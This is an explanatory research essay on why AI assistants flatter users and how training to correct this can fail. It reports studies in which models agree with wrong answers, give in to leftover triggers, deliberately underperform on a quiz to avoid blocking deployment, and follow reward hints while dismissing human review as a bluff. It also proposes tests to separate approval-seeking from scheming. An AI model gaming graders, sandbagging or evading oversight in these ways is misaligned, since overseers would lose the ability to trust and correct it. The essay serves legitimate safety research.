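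Instructions to praise the user made the trained model praise people less, but mostly left its agreement with wrong solutions unchanged or increased it. If a single wish to please had produced both behaviours, instructions that reduced the praise might have reduced the agreement too. The result fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise and agreement have largely separate directions inside a model. However, it comes from a very small model that learned both behaviours by imitation, so it is weak evidence about a large assistant trained on approval.

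Inoculation can also leave the behaviour in place, so that certain prompts still trigger it. In a second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models rarely misbehaved without a system prompt. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back, and prompts about writing code, even "You write secure code", also did so to some degree.

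Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied such triggers more widely in *Conditional misalignment*. They looked at emergent misalignment, in which a narrow fault spreads into broad misconduct, rather than sycophancy. But two of the remedies they tested, adding good examples and further training on good behaviour, are obvious choices for a company whose assistant flatters users. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after each remedy.

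| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from the bad data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer must be a Python string |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | 0.41% when the answer must be a Python string |

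The Python cue shows how misleading an ordinary test can be. If someone asked the model in the middle row for a quick way to make money, it would seem well behaved. They would find the fault only if they asked for the answer in the format of the bad training data.

The bottom row is closest to corrective training, and its result is much better than the one above it. Misconduct was still about ten times as common with the cue as without it, but it was rare in both cases. Dubiński and colleagues warn that a model like this can pass safety tests and give its developers false confidence. They are right, but a developer would still much prefer a rate of 0.41% to one of 22%.

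Inoculation left stronger triggers. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked its name without that instruction, the model identified as Hitler at most 1% of the time in seven of ten training runs, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. It did so almost every time when the instruction was restored. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the persona at substantial rates.

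When a trigger works in spite of its meaning, the behaviour looks like a habit tied to cues, though those cues aren't simply words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced activations closer to those of the original instruction. Similarity in activations predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in text did. A company looking for leftover flattery therefore can't rely on its own sense of which situations resemble the training data.

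Inoculation may remove less than it seems to, even on ordinary prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports an argument by Riché and Warncke that a fixed instruction makes the behaviour depend on features of the training prompt, so the behaviour may seem to disappear at test time partly because the prompt has changed. The content of the instruction must also matter, because Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" did little against sycophancy. If the changed prompt were the whole explanation, those instructions should have worked too.

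The two methods can be combined. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes training an inoculated model to answer normally even when the inoculation prompt is restored. If the leftover behaviour is a habit, this training should work for that prompt and others the model treats as similar, but a trigger nobody has found could remain.

### When the correction goes too far

A model can stop flattering users by ignoring what they say. To measure this, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compared how often models adopt an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopt one from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so changing the answer was an improvement.

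| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a reliable source's suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most suggestions from sources it had good reason to believe. The same thing happened when the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy in individual models. Their instructions warned only against deferring to the user, but the models also became less willing to follow experts and textbooks. Deference to users and deference to these sources fell together, with a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open models, on which the researchers also tried steering.

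These fixes involved no training, so retraining might not have the same side effect. But Irpan and colleagues say that consistency training might teach models to ignore too much, and that their checks for this were not exhaustive.

Giving the model more room to think may reduce the problem. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish its reasoning, giving in to a wrong objection and correcting a real mistake behave like results of a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. With enough room, the two behaviors separate, and user pushback leads to more self-correction than sycophancy. A company that tests its corrected assistant on one-letter answers could therefore mistake stubbornness for honesty, or discard corrective training that would have worked well in full replies.

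*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also tested whether the models were agreeing in order to please the user. The researchers told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private, fact-checking grader would. In both cases, they said its score depended only on being correct. The user's mistaken belief swayed the answers by a similar amount either way. A separate check confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information when it mattered.

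This is fairly good evidence that factual sycophancy in these four frontier models isn't an attempt to win the user's approval. The models seem to give an unsupported opinion too much weight as evidence. If so, corrective training needs to teach them how much weight such an opinion deserves, and there is no approval-seeking motive to remove. The result doesn't cover praise or personal advice, where a user's opinion is less likely to serve as evidence about a fact.

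### Training a model that knows about its graders

If a correction teaches a model only what graders want in particular settings, it should carry over less well to new situations when the model is more aware of its graders during training. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support for this from Schoen and colleagues (2025), whose alignment training carried over significantly less well under that condition.

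An approval-seeking model can treat each corrective example as information about the grader and carry on as before elsewhere. There is no obvious reason to expect this from a set of ordinary habits. But a model can be aware of graders without wanting their approval. If it recognizes training tasks, it might learn a habit of behaving well on tasks that look like them.

In his Redwood Research essay, Mallen argues that repeatedly training against misbehaviour that developers notice can favour models that care about not being noticed. A model that wants reward only for its current reply has little reason to hide what it is doing, but one that wants to be deployed does have a reason. Mallen calls his analysis speculative, and none of the experiments on sycophancy tests this prediction.

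He suggests using inoculation prompting for most of the training and adding a smaller amount of training without it, in areas where developers trust their own judgment of the answers. Developers could also reward a model partly for how it reaches its decisions, using its written reasoning or its activations. He thinks this signal would probably be weak, and that a model could learn to satisfy it without changing much else, but that it would be useful because its errors differ from those of a grader that reads only the answer.

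### Reading a low sycophancy score

Recent assistants do better on their developers' own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, so the company is evidently watching for the opposite fault too. Anthropic also rates Sonnet 5 below its more capable recent models on alignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties".

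A model can improve on one test and still have a high rate on another. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions in the comparison with reliable sources. Half of those suggestions were correct, so the figure isn't a rate of sycophancy, but it suggests that Sonnet 5 is still easy to sway on factual questions.

Results from real conversations are uneven too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The study found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

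We would expect this pattern if training removed habits in some areas and missed them in others. A model that wanted approval could also produce it, if it had learned that people dislike being contradicted about their faith more than about their careers. The classifier may be partly responsible too, because it checked for a willingness to push back, and it is hard to say how much an assistant should push back on someone's belief in an afterlife.

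A low score is similarly ambiguous. Training may have removed only the habits the test looks for. It may have removed a wish for approval, or the model may never have had one. Or the model may want approval, recognize the test and give the candid answers its testers like. Højmark and colleagues found something similar while testing for reward-seeking. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted over what a grader wanted, and explained that graders would reward this choice.

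Similarly, the late o3 checkpoint in the broken-promise experiment would have passed as honest if the researchers had tested only the copy that believed its grader rewarded honesty. Its dishonesty showed only in the promises the other copy broke.

A company could run the same check on an assistant after training it not to flatter. It would make two copies and use invented documents to convince one that evaluators have gone back to rewarding agreement, and the other that they still reward candour. Both sets of documents would discuss agreement equally often. If only the first copy starts flattering people again, the training changed what the model believed about its evaluators but not its wish for their approval. If both stay candid, the company should still test the assistant on the wedding speeches.

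## Whether approval is wanted for itself or as a means

If the copy that expects evaluators to reward agreement starts flattering people again, that is good evidence against a narrow habit, but the company still doesn't know why the assistant wants approval. It may want approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid the retraining that bad ratings bring.

Experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader can't by themselves show whether the model wants approval for itself or as a means to something else. Under oversight, both kinds of model do whatever they believe their overseers reward, so Højmark and colleagues call both reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoint that broke promises for its grader could have been either kind.

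The difference matters once graders lose their power over the model. A model that pleases graders only to protect some other goal has no reason to continue when they can no longer affect that goal.

Carlsmith illustrates this with an engineer whose employer has connected his brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make him better at building widgets. He would rather compose music, and he hopes to escape with his love of music intact. If building excellent widgets stops the machine from changing him, he should build them. A model could please its graders for the same reason, though Carlsmith leaves open whether high reward protects a model's goals.

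The further goal needn't be sinister. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model seeks high reward because it wants its designers to get raises.

### An offer that exposes the model

The honest tests in Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers are meant to distinguish models that care only about reward in the current episode from models with plans for later. A model of the first kind should accept a truthful offer to control its own reward, because it loses nothing it values by giving up its chance of deployment. A model with later plans should decline the offer to keep those plans hidden.

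A company could adapt the test to flattery by truthfully telling an assistant that one reviewer gives top marks for unearned praise, and that the marks will stand. The company would also say that it reads the reviews afterwards and retrains any assistant that flattered for marks.

In a simplified version of the choice, the assistant should flatter if:

p × R > r + c

Here p is the chance that the offer is genuine, and R is what the top marks are worth to the assistant, either in themselves or for what they bring. r is the value of an honest review to the assistant, and c is the expected loss from exposure.

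Suppose R is 10 and r is 1. For an assistant that wants only this reviewer's approval, the cost of exposure, c, is 0, so it should flatter if it thinks the offer has more than a 10% chance of being genuine. A long-term planner that sets c at 20 should decline even if it is certain the offer is genuine. If it sets c at 0.5, it should flatter when p is above 15%.

| What the assistant believes | Wants approval now, for itself | Wants approval for a later goal |
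| --- | --- | --- |
| The offer is genuine and exposure is costly | Accepts | Declines |
| The offer is almost certainly a trick | Declines | Declines |
| The offer is genuine and exposure costs little | Accepts | May accept |

The test can show whether approval is wanted for itself or as a means, but only if the beliefs in the first row hold. An assistant that just wants to give good reviews would decline the offer in every row, so a refusal is weak evidence of a hidden plan.

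### Why the offer may fail

The model has little reason to trust the offer because, as Mallen points out, developers could interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train against what it did. Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to be more trusting, though he isn't confident that either would work. If they penalize models that accept the offer, later models might learn only to disbelieve it.

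Developers could instead train the model on synthetic documents to convince it that such offers are genuine. In a comment on the forum summary of the work by Højmark and colleagues, one of the researchers says that, in their personal opinion, this may stop working on more capable models, which will notice the false claims more easily. A developer that often implants false beliefs would also find it harder to build a reputation for honesty.

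The model must also weigh the consequences sensibly. Mallen worries that a model that has pursued episode reward throughout training might still decline in an honest test, because avoiding anything that gets it removed would be natural for it. It would then look like a model that wants deployment. He is less worried about a small long-term motive mixed with a strong wish for reward, since the large immediate gain should still outweigh it.

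The offer in an honest test must also be worth a lot to a model that wants approval now and almost nothing to one with other plans. *Making deals with AIs*, a forum post, suggests that developers might pay misaligned models enough that they would rather reveal themselves than gamble on an escape. A long-term planner could accept a deal like that, so accepting it wouldn't show that a model wants approval for itself.

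### The checkpoint that followed the hint

An experiment on o3 has some features of a fair test of this question, although nobody designed it as one. It grew out of work on OpenAI's capabilities training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment blog. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming became more common during training, even in a task where the model's reasoning didn't get longer. They warn that it "may be hard to classify definitively as terminal rather than instrumental".

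One of their transcripts seems to show a model that wants only its current grade. The task has the model fill in a private survey that will decide its powers in a later deployment, then submit a copy to a safety board. While deciding what to tell the board, the model wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." A model planning for later influence should also have cared about the deployment. But this is a single selected passage, and the researchers say the written reasoning doesn't directly reveal why the model misbehaved in such tasks.

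*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler task from the same line of work. The model must produce a number, and the prompt includes a hint that odd numbers earn reward, contrary to the user's instruction. Højmark and colleagues' example, in which the model answered "4", swapped odd and even. The late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released version of o3.

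The model didn't follow the hint when the reward field had a name like "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt. The late checkpoint even decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned.

Two variations added a risk of being caught. In the first, the prompt gave the percentage of answers that someone would check against the user's instructions. The model responded somewhat to this figure but sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. In the second, the prompt stated that a human would read the reasoning behind any answer that broke the instructions. The late checkpoint still broke them in some runs, often dismissing the warning as a bluff in its reasoning. In one case it concluded that "there is no actual human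 review".

### Two readings of the same behaviour

In the comments under the post, two people disagreed about what this reveals. Both were giving personal opinions.

One commenter argued that only a model close to an episode-limited reward-seeker would behave like this. A schemer, or a model that wanted deployment, would be foolish to expose itself for the sake of an odd number. Developers can easily find such a blatant fault, and the commenter thinks they have methods, such as inoculation prompting, that remove it mostly for the right reasons, so a model that wanted to keep its motives would have much to lose. The argument relies on what the model chose, so it doesn't need the model's written reasoning to be clear.

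The other commenter, who worked on the experiment, had often heard people call the checkpoint "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and find it less worrying for that reason, but concluded that "we can't tell what it is". Talk of reward doesn't distinguish a schemer from a terminal reward seeker. Hebbar, quoted in the same discussion, writes that schemers "think about reward just as often as terminal reward seekers".

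This commenter also doubts that the model knowingly accepted exposure. Almost any prompt led the model to speculate at length about what its developers wanted it to think they wanted. It might decide that nobody would catch it, that the developers intended the exploit, or that they wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. A model that believes any of these things isn't choosing reward over staying undetected.

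Getting caught might not have had serious consequences for the model. Capabilities training had put little pressure on it to seem aligned, and developers rarely pay to retrain a model because of a trick in a toy task. OpenAI went on to release o3, which, according to the commenter, still exploited flaws in its scoring and behaved well partly because it recognised tests. A model with long-term plans could also have learned to pursue reward without thinking about those plans each time, because pursuing reward had always worked in training.

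The first commenter accepted that o3 was not the most encouraging example of removing a motive, but still thought the hack would be a bad idea for a coherent schemer. The second doubted that o3 was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. They still disagreed about whether the experiment was evidence against such a goal.

A single run in which a model follows the hint despite a threat of review is weak evidence that the model is episode-limited. Suppose, for illustration, that an episode-limited model would follow the hint in half of such runs, and a planner that doubts the threat would do so in a quarter. One such result would then only double the odds in favour of the episode-limited model. Repeating the prompt wouldn't double the odds each time, because the runs all depend on the same doubts about the threat. A stronger test would first establish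 that the model believed the threat and expected to lose something if exposed.

### One conversation or all of them

Even a perfect honest test mainly measures how far ahead a model looks. A model can want approval for its own sake and still decline the offer, because it also wants approval in next month's conversations. Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that a model that wants the reward training pushes it towards also wants reward "over all time". Training gives a direct reason to expect only the first of these desires.

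Whether training discourages a model from caring about other copies' scores depends on whether their episodes affect each other. If several copies work on one program and each is scored on its own part, a copy that cares about all the scores might spend time fixing another copy's code and lose points on its own part. Training then favours copies that care only about their own scores. If each copy works alone, caring about the others' scores may never lower its own score, so this wider goal could survive.

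A model that wants approval for itself may also have to decide what counts as "itself". Much of the text it learns from treats an assistant like ChatGPT as a single character, and a model that adopts that view could want approval for every copy, in every conversation. This goal is similar enough to wanting approval for one copy that a little training might narrow it, or a little reflection might turn the narrower goal into the wider one. Mallen suspects that reflection favours long-term goals, because a model that cares only about current reward has little reason to pass its goals on.

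Developers' choices also affect how far ahead a model plans. If a company judges an assistant on a whole month of work at once, that month is a single episode in Mallen's sense, and even an episode-limited model has reason to plan for all of it.

OpenAI's work on o3 offers some evidence that later consequences influence the model's behavior. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya discuss, the model answers quiz questions after learning that a high score will block its deployment. Misbehavior, mainly deliberate underperformance, occurred in 1.7% of samples from the late checkpoint and 10.8% from the released o3. They believe that consequences for deployment or restrictions on its abilities at least partly motivated the released model.

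A model that wanted only a high quiz score would have answered as well as it could, so the result makes it less likely that o3 cared only about the visible score. It does not establish that o3 wanted deployment for its own sake, because o3 may have believed that a hidden grader or the user preferred the lower score.

Developers could test a model's motives by having one copy check another copy's work and rewarding it for reporting faults. This test doesn't require the model to trust an unusual offer. Mallen expects an episode-limited model to report the faults, since hiding them would risk its own reward for no gain. A model that wants approval for all its copies might keep quiet. An agreeable model that dislikes criticising anyone might also keep quiet, so developers should check whether the model is just as lenient with other companies' models.

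### How a means could become an end

A model's motive may also change while its behaviour stays the same. Someone who starts saving for a house may keep saving after giving up on the house. Mallen suggests that training could change a scheming model's motive in a similar way.

A schemer, which seeks approval as a means to a further goal, needs more reasoning than a model that seeks approval for its own sake. It has to keep track of that goal and be ready to stop seeking approval when approval no longer serves it. If approval serves the goal throughout training, this extra reasoning never changes the model's actions. Mallen thinks the reasoning might gradually disappear, leaving a model that seeks approval, or deployment, for its own sake.

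Disuse alone needn't erase anything, though. If a computation has no effect on a model's answers, reward gives training no reason to strengthen or weaken it. It would fade only if something else wore it down, such as new learning that overwrites it or weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each step. In the simplest case, an unused weight changes like this:

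weight after n steps = original weight × (1 − d)^n

If each training step shrinks an unused weight by 0.001%, about 90% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps and 37% after 100,000. Real networks reuse the same weights for many purposes, so this calculation can't predict how long a goal would last, but it shows that a short training run could leave an unused goal largely intact.

A goal that the model no longer uses could therefore be gone or only dormant. The planner in the forum dispute, which pursues reward without thinking about its plans, would have a dormant goal. In training, it would behave exactly like a model for which reward had become an end in itself.

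To tell whether a model wants approval for itself or as a means, researchers would need a model organism with a known further goal. For example, they could train a model to want to stay in service at a particular hospital and to believe that good ratings keep it there. They would then train it for a long time on tasks where high ratings always serve that goal, and save snapshots along the way.

Next, they would convince each snapshot that the hospital has signed a permanent contract and will ignore all ratings, and attach a small penalty to seeking them. An early snapshot should stop flattering its raters. If a late one continues, the researchers could change what it believes the raters like, to check whether the flattery is just a habit. They could then ask it to think about why ratings matter before it answers. If it then stops flattering, its original goal was probably dormant. If it keeps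 seeking good ratings, adapts to the raters' new tastes and no longer chooses the hospital when ratings aren't involved, approval has probably become an end in itself.
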